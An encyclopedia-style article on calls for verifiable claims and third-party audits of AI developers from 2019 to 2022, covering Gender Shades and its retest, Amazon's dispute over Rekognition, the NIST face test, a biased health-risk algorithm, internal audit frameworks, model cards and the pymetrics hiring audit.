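# Machine learning researchers' calls for third-party audits and verifiable claims, 2019 to 2022

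## What verifiable claims and third-party audits are, and why researchers asked for them

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers in and around artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories published a series of proposals for checking what AI developers claim about their own work. A developer here is any organisation that builds an AI system and makes claims about it, such as that a translation service keeps documents private or that a hiring tool treats men and women alike. The researchers wanted developers to make claims that evidence could count against, and to give outsiders a way to gather that evidence. Most of the proposals included independent audits, alongside ideas such as cash rewards for outsiders who find faults and logs of how a developer built and tested its system.

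The term "verifiable claim" has a fairly settled meaning in this writing, but companies have used "third-party audit" for arrangements that others in the field would call something else.

### What makes a claim verifiable

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The evidence has to make the claim more or less probable, but it does not have to settle whether the claim is true.

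Computer scientists also use "verify" in a much stricter sense. In formal verification, someone proves mathematically that software has a certain property, and the conclusion is certain if the proof's assumptions hold. Brundage and colleagues mostly set that sense aside, because most of what people want to know about an AI developer, such as whether it followed its own rules on data, cannot be proved mathematically.

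"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) gives sample claims that a developer might make, some much easier to check than others. If a developer promises to follow its written protocols for using data, an inspector can compare those protocols with the developer's records. Another sample claim is a promise to act, broadly, in line with society's interests. It is hard to say what record would contradict that promise, at least until someone specifies which interests it covers and how to measure them.

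Suppose a developer claims that its system fails in fewer than 1% of cases. An examiner runs 500 cases drawn at random from the kind the system handles and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^500, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives the same estimate as 3/500. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so the examiner can put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.6%, which supports the developer's claim. One failure among the 500 would raise the bound to about 0.95%, and two would push it past 1%.

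The same 500 results do not support a claim of "under 0.1%". A system that fails once in every thousand cases would get through 500 of them without a failure about 61% of the time. Supporting the claim would take around 3,000 cases without a failure. No number of cases would test the claim "our system is safe", because it does not specify what counts as a failure or how many failures are too many. Brundage and colleagues conceded that this is a general problem with their approach. Narrow properties are easier to verify than broad ones, but the public usually cares about the broad ones.

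They also borrowed a format for this kind of reasoning, called Claims, Arguments, and Evidence, from safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In the example, the claim is the failure rate and the evidence is the 500 results. The argument is the statistical step that links them, and the assumption that the 500 cases resemble the ones the system will meet in use. A developer could get that assumption wrong, or cheat. It might draw the cases from an unusually easy month, or fix the faults that a first run exposed and then report a second run on the same cases. A member of the public who reads "no failures in 500 tests" cannot rule out either, so auditors are supposed to check.

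### Internal, commissioned and outside audits

An audit is a structured check of an organisation's conduct or system against stated claims, rules or norms. In an internal audit, the developer's employees do the checking. In a commissioned audit, the developer invites or pays an external party to do it. In an outside audit, an external party does it without the developer's cooperation.

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, gave examples of each. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, had the consultancy ORCAA audit its product, then put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. ProPublica journalists analysed a commercial score for predicting reoffending, without a contract with the company that sold it.

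Auditors with more access to a system can usually publish less about it. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) pointed out that outsiders usually get only a system's outputs, while developers guard the training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. Employees can examine all of it before the product ships, but they rarely tell the public what they found. In the Marketplace interview *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Costanza-Chock added that hired auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, which leaves outsiders, who have the least access, as the only auditors who routinely publish.

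Researchers in this literature agree that a developer's own staff are not a third party, but they disagree about auditors whom the developer pays. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call this kind of paid audit "second-party" and reserve "third-party" for audits by people with no contractual relationship to the company. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) makes the same distinction, under which audits by the "big four" consulting firms are second-party.

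Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, described an older convention from other industries, in which a second-party audit is one that a customer carries out or commissions to check whether a supplier is keeping to its contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body is hired specifically for the job, and the company being audited may do the hiring. The paper's example is the non-profit that Facebook hired to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Investigations by journalists and academics, however valuable, do not conventionally count as audits. ProPublica's analysis, which Costanza-Chock and colleagues offer as a widely cited third-party audit, is therefore not an audit under the older convention. Inioluwa Deborah Raji co-wrote both papers, within months of each other, so the difference looks more like unsettled vocabulary than a disagreement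 between researchers.

The choice of term has mattered in practice, though. Two researchers, Wilson and Mislove, worked as contractors to examine the code of pymetrics, another candidate-screening company. When pymetrics marketed the published study as a "third-party audit", members of the research community around FAccT, the conference that had accepted the study, objected in an open letter. The company had funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors.

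Later texts consider auditors' access to systems as well as their funding. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats an evaluation by outside contractors as a form of self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. It also requires that the auditor have formal access to the system, which excludes most journalists. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) proposes the name "black box audits" for independent checks without inside access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a leading AI company must rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information", partly because a company may run its most dangerous systems only internally, where people testing the public product would not encounter them. They do not rule out auditors paid by the developer, but they want financial ties disclosed and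 think other ways of paying auditors need urgent study.

Developers typically give auditors access to their records through a private contract, which, according to Brundage and colleagues in 2026, lets them influence the audit's timing, scope and publication. Researchers who worry most about that influence define a third-party audit by whether the auditor has a contract with the developer, while those who most want to check what outsiders cannot see define it by the auditor's access. Either definition is defensible, but because both are in use, readers learn little from the term "third-party audit" unless they know who paid the auditor and what the auditor could see.

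### Principles without checks

By 2019, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had all published ethical principles for their AI work. Brundage and colleagues wrote that over 80 AI organisations had done so, which is slightly imprecise because their source, Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), counted at least 84 "public-private initiatives", not organisations. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 84 documents, some of them from the same issuers, such as Microsoft and IBM. Private companies issued only 19 of these documents and government agencies issued 18, while universities, non-profits and others issued the rest. Most of the documents (88%) came out after 2016.

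The documents broadly shared the same principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, and justice or fairness in 68. They differed much more in how they defined those principles and what they recommended doing about them. Jobin and colleagues also found that suggestions for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, and suggestions for technical solutions mostly from the private sector.

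A general commitment to fairness has the same defect as the claim "our system is safe". In 2020, Raji and colleagues reported the criticism that AI principles were vague and gave little or no means of accountability, and cited Mittelstadt's point that the industry had no proven methods for putting them into practice. Outsiders could seldom see enough of a company's conduct to compare it with the stated principles, so a company that followed its principles carefully could look much the same to them as one that ignored them.

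Critics suspected "ethics-washing", a term that Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner complained that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation". One example was a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference how ethically the company acted, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Wagner's minimum criteria for taking an ethics commitment seriously included a mechanism for external, independent oversight.

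The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which was then drafting ethics guidelines. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics-washing as cultivating ethical debate in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies and four were philosophers. Its draft no longer contained any non-negotiable "red lines", though Metzinger thought the guidelines much better than anything China or the United States had. In December, MIT Technology Review's *In 2020, let's stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something* (2019) gave as its sharpest example a Google ethics board that had no power to veto projects and dissolved after a backlash over some of its members.

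The principles may have been sincere. Ethics-washing is a charge about motives, which critics could not observe directly, and a sincere developer had no good way to answer it. Some people inside the industry therefore had their own reason to want outside checks.

### Who asked, and when

The calls came from three groups with somewhat different worries. Fairness researchers had seen outside audits reveal that facial analysis software worked much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But such audits tended to come after a product had been released and had already done harm. Raji and colleagues, most of them Google employees in 2020, therefore proposed that companies audit their own systems during development.

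Policy and safety staff at laboratories were more concerned with competition. Brundage and colleagues feared a "race to the bottom" in which developers cut corners on safety, security, privacy or fairness because they suspect that their rivals are doing so. A developer that can check a rival's claims has less reason to assume the worst. Brundage and colleagues compared this to arms control, where states face a harsher version of the same problem. The lead authors included Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI and two researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER's announcement, *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*, counted 58 co-authors, who came from universities, think tanks and other companies. The group thought regulation was also necessary, because consumers might never demand verification, and even a claim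 found to be false may go uncorrected if the people it harms have little political power.

Academics in law and governance drew on the history of auditing in other fields. In 2022, Raji and colleagues, a group from Berkeley and Stanford, compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and warned that auditors have often been compromised where the audited company selects or pays them. They thought AI policy relied too heavily on companies' internal audits. The groups overlapped. Raji belongs to the first and the last, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed the 2020 report with affiliations at both OpenAI and the University of Toronto.

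The main texts, with a few events that bear on them, run as follows:

- April 2019: A workshop in San Francisco on trust in AI development started the work that became *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Brundage and colleagues later narrowed the subject to verifiable claims, partly in response to reviewers.
- June 2019: Jobin and colleagues and Mittelstadt released their studies of AI ethics principles.
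- July 2019: Amanda Askell, Brundage and Hadfield published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Brundage and colleagues cite on the danger of racing.
- January 2020: Raji and colleagues presented *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* at a conference in Barcelona.
- April 2020: Brundage and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, with ten recommended mechanisms.
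- 2021: Twitter offered prizes to outsiders who could show bias in its image-cropping code, and New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe the law as the first of its kind in the United States.
- First half of 2022: The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy and research group, published a paper on how to run bounties for algorithmic harms.
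- June 2022: Costanza-Chock and colleagues presented *Who Audits the Auditors?* in Seoul.
- August 2022: Raji and colleagues presented *Outsider Oversight* in Oxford.

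## Audits made from outside, without the company's help

Researchers who asked AI developers to accept audits could already point to three companies that had each improved a product after outsiders tested it uninvited. The products guessed a person's gender from a photograph, and the outsiders had only the access available to any paying customer.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, were offering in spring 2017. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had a personal reason to test them. In written testimony for a congressional hearing, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) recalled that facial analysis software had failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask.

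Developers usually tested such software on photo collections with few dark-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, dark-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people. Misclassifying a third of them would add only about 1.5 percentage points to a classifier's overall error rate, which a developer could easily overlook.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because women held many of the seats there and because skin colour differs so much between the African and the Nordic countries. A dermatologist rated each face on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers classed types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker". They preferred skin type to race because racial categories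 vary from country to country and cover a wide range of complexions. They treated gender more crudely, using names, titles and appearance to label each portrait "male" or "female", because the companies' software offered only those two labels.

The three classifiers correctly classified 87.9% to 93.7% of all the faces in the set, but they misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the set but accounted for more than 60% of each classifier's errors. Buolamwini told Congress that the error rate for women with the darkest skin went as high as 47%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

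Worse photographs from the African parliaments are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were comparable to the European ones in resolution and included 91 lighter-skinned people. The pattern held, and the only people Microsoft's classifier got wrong in this set were darker-skinned women. The researchers suspected that the companies had trained their software on too few faces with certain shapes or styles of gender presentation, but this is hard to confirm from outside because none of the companies had described its training data.

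### The retest

In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) examined how the companies had responded to the first audit, *Gender Shades*, and described how its team had notified them. Computer security researchers usually warn a vendor about a flaw before telling the public, and the *Gender Shades* team did much the same. On 19 December 2017 it sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them, and in February 2018 it published the names. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after the warning, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

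On 21 August 2018 Buolamwini and Raji ran the same portraits through the new versions. They also tested Amazon's Rekognition and a classifier from Kairos, a small company, neither of which was in the first audit. The table gives the percentage of faces each product misclassified.

| Product | Test | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
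| Microsoft | 2017 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Microsoft | 2018 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 2017 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| Face++ | 2018 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 2017 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |
| IBM | 2018 | 17.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | 2018 | 31.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Kairos | 2018 | 22.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

The set contains about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's classifier got roughly 56 of them wrong in 2017 and four in 2018, while IBM's errors fell from 94 to 46. These drops are too large to be sampling noise. The companies also improved most where the audit had found the worst results. Overall error fell too, so results for other groups did not get much worse.

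It is unclear whether the audit caused the improvement, because nobody assigned companies at random to be named or left alone. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked large, well-known vendors, which might have improved their software anyway. Buolamwini and Raji then picked Amazon because police were using Rekognition, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the first study, so the audit may already have influenced Kairos. Amazon and Kairos did about as badly in 2018 as the named companies had a year earlier, as one would expect if naming made the difference. The main problem is that nobody had tested either product in 2017, so there is no way to compare how fast the two groups were improving.

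The companies' own statements are better evidence of what caused the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and both attributed the gains largely to better training data. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reported that IBM's contact with Buolamwini had also informed a new database of a million faces. For Megvii, the only evidence is the timing, though Buolamwini and Raji searched English-language sources and could have missed a response in Chinese. It seems that the audit prompted IBM and Microsoft to act, but that nobody knows how much of the improvement would have come without it.

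The retest used the same photographs as the original audit. Buolamwini and Raji had not shared them with any company, but the 2018 paper described them in enough detail for a company to assemble a near copy, and IBM did. A developer could use such a copy to tune its software to well-lit portraits of politicians without improving it much on ordinary snapshots. Buolamwini and Raji raised this possibility and proposed testing on a new set of faces.

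On its own copy of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while Buolamwini and Raji had counted every answer, as a customer who ignored the confidence scores would. Both numbers may well be accurate, but they give very different impressions of the product when reported alone.

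### Amazon's objections

The press reported on the retest in late January 2019, and Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), responded within a day. Matt Wood, AWS's general manager for AI, called the research misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Confidence scores became one of the main points in Amazon's dispute with the auditors.

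Wood mainly objected that the researchers had tested the wrong feature. Rekognition offers facial analysis, which labels a face as male, smiling or wearing glasses, and facial recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. Police looking for a suspect mostly want facial recognition, and Wood wrote that the two features rely on different technology and different training data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, similarly criticised journalists for confusing the two.

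Amazon was right that an error rate for guessing gender is not an error rate for matching faces. Buolamwini replied that companies need to check every face-analysis system for bias, and that police can use gender labels to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Her answer does not show that Rekognition's face matching was biased, only that Amazon had good reason to find out and publish the results.

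Wood also objected that the researchers had not said what confidence threshold they used, and noted that Amazon recommended 99% for police work. But the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Amazon's police customers, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a threshold. Strict thresholds also present a technical problem. In the 2017 audit, IBM's software was close to fully confident about lighter-skinned faces and noticeably less confident about darker-skinned women. If other products behave similarly, a strict threshold removes many of the errors by withholding results, most often for the group that the software already serves worst.

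Finally, Wood said that the researchers had tested an outdated version. According to Wood, Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018, and its own test on more than 12,000 photographs, of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in accuracy. If this is true, a company the first audit had not named was improving around the same time, which weakens the case that being named led companies to improve. But Amazon did not publish the photographs, so outsiders could not check the result. Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version. Other critics pointed out that ethnic groups are a poor substitute for skin type, since people in the same group vary widely in complexion.

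Many of these replies appeared in an open letter that AI researchers published around the start of April 2019. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner*, the 26 signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS, and staff of Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* put the number at around 45, presumably because people kept signing. The signatories asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, arguing that the laws and safeguards Amazon said it favoured did not yet exist. Amazon had complained that it could not reproduce the study, and the signatories replied that IBM and Microsoft had done so, as Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*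 reported.

Amazon went on selling facial recognition to police for another fourteen months. In June 2020, during the protests against racism after George Floyd's killing, it announced a one-year pause, which it later extended indefinitely. IBM left the facial recognition business the same month, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until Congress regulated it. Campaigners, shareholders and members of Congress had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years by then, so the audits probably helped. But the companies acted within days of each other at the height of the protests, so it is hard to credit the audits with most of the change.

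### The government's larger test

In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the face-matching test that had been missing from the dispute over Rekognition. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people from police, visa and border records.

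Face recognition software can make two kinds of error. In a false negative, it fails to recognise that two photographs show the same person, who may then have to try again or show a passport. In a false positive, it matches two different people, which can make an innocent person a suspect in a police search. When the software compared just two photographs, false positives were typically 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training matter. When the software searched a whole database for a match, Black women had the highest rates of false positives, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups.

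The auditors' concern about gender classification therefore also applied to recognition across much of the industry. NIST's report could not settle the argument about Rekognition because Amazon was not among the developers tested. NIST runs software that companies submit voluntarily, and Wood had written that Rekognition was too large and too dependent on Amazon's own computers for anyone to download. NIST's test was far larger than *Gender Shades* and measured something closer to what police do, but it depended on the developers' cooperation, while Buolamwini and Raji could test Amazon's product without asking the company.

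### When the outputs are not enough

Buolamwini and Gebru could judge the classifiers from their outputs because they had a reasonable idea of the right answer for each portrait. With many systems, outsiders don't have a right answer to compare the outputs against. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) studied one such system.

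American hospitals and insurers use software to decide which patients should get extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or additional appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used commercial product of this kind with records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from a large teaching hospital, one of the product's customers. For each patient, the team had the algorithm's inputs and risk score, along with later diagnoses, test results and medical costs. The team worked independently of the software's manufacturer at first, but it needed the hospital's data to do the audit.

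The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their score was in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the algorithm had treated equally sick patients equally, the share of Black patients in the group put forward would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

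The developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. The algorithm did not use race. Sicker patients generally do cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients, partly because they have a harder time getting care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, and in doing so it rated many sick Black patients as needing little help.

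If the team had only been able to submit records and read the scores, as the *Gender Shades* auditors did with faces, changing a patient's race would not have changed the score, because race was not an input. Black patients might have had higher or lower scores on average, but the team could not have said whether the difference was justified. Even checking the scores against later costs would have made the algorithm look fair. The team needed a separate measure of health to see the bias, and had to know that the algorithm was predicting cost in order to explain it.

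Knowing the cause, Obermeyer and colleagues could also test a repair. They trained their own versions of the algorithm on the hospital's data, and Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. They then approached the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem on its own records of about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A version that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This experiment used past records, so it is evidence that the company cooperated and that a repair was feasible, but not of what hospitals went on to use.

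### Harms and limits of outside audits

The researchers who had audited facial analysis systems soon criticized their own method. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues, including Buolamwini, warned that well-meant audits can harm the people they are supposed to protect, and set out five ethical concerns.

Audits of facial recognition raised a privacy problem. An auditor has to collect and label photographs of darker-skinned women to show that software fails on them, and a company that wants to fix the problem has to collect many more. IBM built a database of a million faces in response to the kind of failure that *Gender Shades* had exposed, using pictures that people had uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr. The pictures' licences allowed reuse, but the people in them had never agreed to help train or test facial recognition.

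A second concern was scope. An audit that names a few companies and tests one task on four groups of people gives those companies a clear target, which is probably part of why *Gender Shades* worked, but it also gives them a reason to fix only that task for only those groups. Publishing the test in detail makes this worse because developers can tune their products to it. If auditors keep the details secret, however, companies can complain, as Amazon did, that nobody can reproduce the results. Auditors also risk breaching a company's terms of service, or even US computer crime law, when they test a product in ways the company has not approved.

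The people affected by face recognition may not want it to be more accurate, because a system that works equally well on everyone is also a more effective tool for watching them. Buolamwini told Congress that such tools could be abused "regardless of accuracy" and asked it to halt police use of the technology until the law had caught up.

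## Audits made inside companies or by invitation

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji and colleagues, proposed internal audits that start while a product is still only a proposal, long before an outside auditor could test it. Later in 2020, two companies that sell hiring software invited outside auditors in, an arrangement between an internal audit and a fully independent one.

### Five stages before a launch

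Raji and colleagues called their framework SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact is any document or record produced during a product's development. A dedicated team of employees runs the audit and measures the product against the company's own AI principles.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review what the product is for and whom it could affect | Statement of principles, product requirements, ethical review, social impact assessment |
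| Mapping | Find out who is building the product and how, and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved, notes from interviews with staff |
| Artifact collection | Check that the development team's records exist, and fill the gaps | Audit checklist, model cards, datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend what to do | Final risk analysis, plan for fixing problems, design history file, summary report |

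Much of this comes from industries where engineers routinely keep such records. The list of failures follows failure modes and effects analysis, a method common in aerospace, in which a team works through the ways a design could go wrong and uses the results to decide what to test. The design history file, a kind of audit trail, comes from the medical device industry. In the risk chart, auditors rate each risk high, mid or low based on how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do.

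The paper follows an invented consultancy, Company X, through two projects. In one, a client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the risks seem to go little further than a few annoyed customers. While mapping possible failures, the auditors realise that the booth will work less well for people who smile differently, such as some autistic people, or people from cultures where it is normal to look serious in photographs. They then collect the records for CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs used to train the smile detector. More than three-quarters of the people in it are 45 or younger, and the mix of skin tones is even more lopsided.

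In testing, the auditors try images chosen to confuse the detector and find that it does worse on groups that are rare in the data. They also flag a privacy risk, since the booth handles images of people's faces. At the reflection stage, they might recommend retraining the detector on more varied faces and leaving the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and Company X could go ahead with changes like these.

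The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. The auditors would already find grave risks at the mapping stage, because a false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could end in a child's death. They would test the tool on varied profiles to see whether it had learned to associate risk with race or poverty. Raji and colleagues suggest that Company X might stall or cancel the project.

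These examples explain how the documents fit together but are not evidence that a real company would cancel a paying client's project. The framework also doesn't specify which products a company should audit, or how unequal a system's results can be before auditors object. Safety engineers usually set a threshold below which they tolerate a risk, and Raji and colleagues hoped someone could develop similar thresholds for ethics.

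### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Internal auditors depend heavily on developers' documentation, and in 2018 developers had no standard way to write it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet for a dataset explains why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected the data and what it is suitable for.

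In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that trained models be accompanied by a model card, a document of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The results section matters most for fairness because it breaks performance down by group and by combinations of groups. If Microsoft or IBM had published such a card for its gender classifier in 2017, customers could have read the error rate for darker-skinned women before *Gender Shades* reported it.

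Developers who write model cards choose which tests to run and which groups to report results for. They can also withhold proprietary details and say very little about training data. A good model card contains verifiable claims, but a company can publish one that nobody outside the company has checked.

By 2019 researchers and companies had produced so many documentation templates, ranging from one page to more than ten, that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include large AI companies, started a project to consolidate them. In *ABOUT ML*, Raji and Yang (2019) described a steering committee of 30 people who would approve drafts after public comment by "rough consensus", as internet standards bodies do. They noted that the existing corporate templates came mostly from multinationals, and that nobody had recorded what people affected by AI systems wanted to know. The project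 therefore planned to consult panels of people often overlooked in technology policy. It would produce recommendations rather than strict requirements, which made them easier to adopt but gave auditors no fixed minimum to check a company against.

Model cards spread widely. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, adopted the format. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 cards on the platform and found that developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. An auditor would probably read the limitations and evaluation sections first.

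The largest developers moved on to longer documents. OpenAI's 2020 model card for GPT-3 was still short, but its "system card" for GPT-4, in March 2023, ran to about 60 pages and covered the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself. Mitchell and colleagues had mostly wanted error rates by group, while the GPT-4 card was largely about dangerous uses, such as help with weapons, and described tests by outside experts. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards with their major releases, some well over 100 pages long. Readers learn far more from these than from a two-page card, but the developer still writes them and decides what to leave out.

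Longer documents have not made the industry as a whole much more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from changes to the questions and to the list of companies, so the trend is less certain than it looks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The index's researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort each company put into taking part.

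### The four-fifths rule

In American hiring, auditors do have a threshold, the four-fifths rule. This rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines tests for "adverse impact", meaning that a selection process which looks neutral puts some group at a substantial disadvantage. A group's selection rate is a sign of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer selects 30% of female applicants and 40% of male applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which is below 0.8. If it selected 32% of the women, the ratio would be exactly 0.8 and the process would pass.

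The ratio means little when there are few applicants. With 50 women and 50 men, the rates above amount to 15 and 20 people, and a process that favoured neither group would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. With 500 of each, it would do so about 0.1% of the time. Auditors therefore often add a test of statistical significance.

The result also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve, with the women's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If the employer sets a cut-off that half the men pass, about 42% of the women pass too, and the ratio of 0.84 complies with the rule. If only a tenth of the men pass, about 7% of the women do, and the ratio drops to 0.69, which breaks the rule even though the test and the applicants are the same.

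A selection process can pass separate tests for racial and gender bias but fail for people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men apply, and the selection rate is 30% for Black women and white men and 50% for the other two groups. Men and women each have an overall rate of 40%, as do Black and white applicants, so the ratios for gender and race are both 1. Yet Black women's rate is only 0.6 of the highest group's. Mitchell and colleagues cited a real example, a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw no discrimination against Black women because the company hired many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men in the factories.

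Frida Polli, the chief executive of pymetrics, told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule is a "minimum standard for avoiding bias" and that most common hiring practices fail it.

### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics, which screens job applicants, has them play twelve short games and recommends those who play like the employer's best current staff. The company claims that every model it deploys satisfies the four-fifths rule. A team from Northeastern University checked that claim in summer 2020, and *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

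The auditors asked whether the code calculated the ratio correctly, whether the models used race or gender as inputs, and whether a dishonest client could trick the software into approving a biased model. They also examined the company's safeguards against staff mistakes and whether its data preparation distorted the bias test. They agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they considered outside their expertise as computer scientists.

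The auditors had unusually good access to source code, internal manuals and the working files from seven completed client projects, one of them with its full data. They also kept their test methods secret from pymetrics. But they had to assume the company was acting in good faith. It had selected the seven sets of files itself, five of them at random, and the auditors' main check was to watch an employee build and deploy a model.

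The contract, which Northeastern University made public, set the price at $104,465. Wilson and colleagues had considered working for free to avoid a conflict of interest, but feared setting a precedent that would shut out auditors with no other income. They took the money as a grant to the university instead. In their final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues describe all the payments as "up-front", although under the contract the last third was due within 30 days of the project's completion date. The published paper states only that all the money arrived before the auditors delivered their findings. Pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problems before publication, but no right to edit the report.

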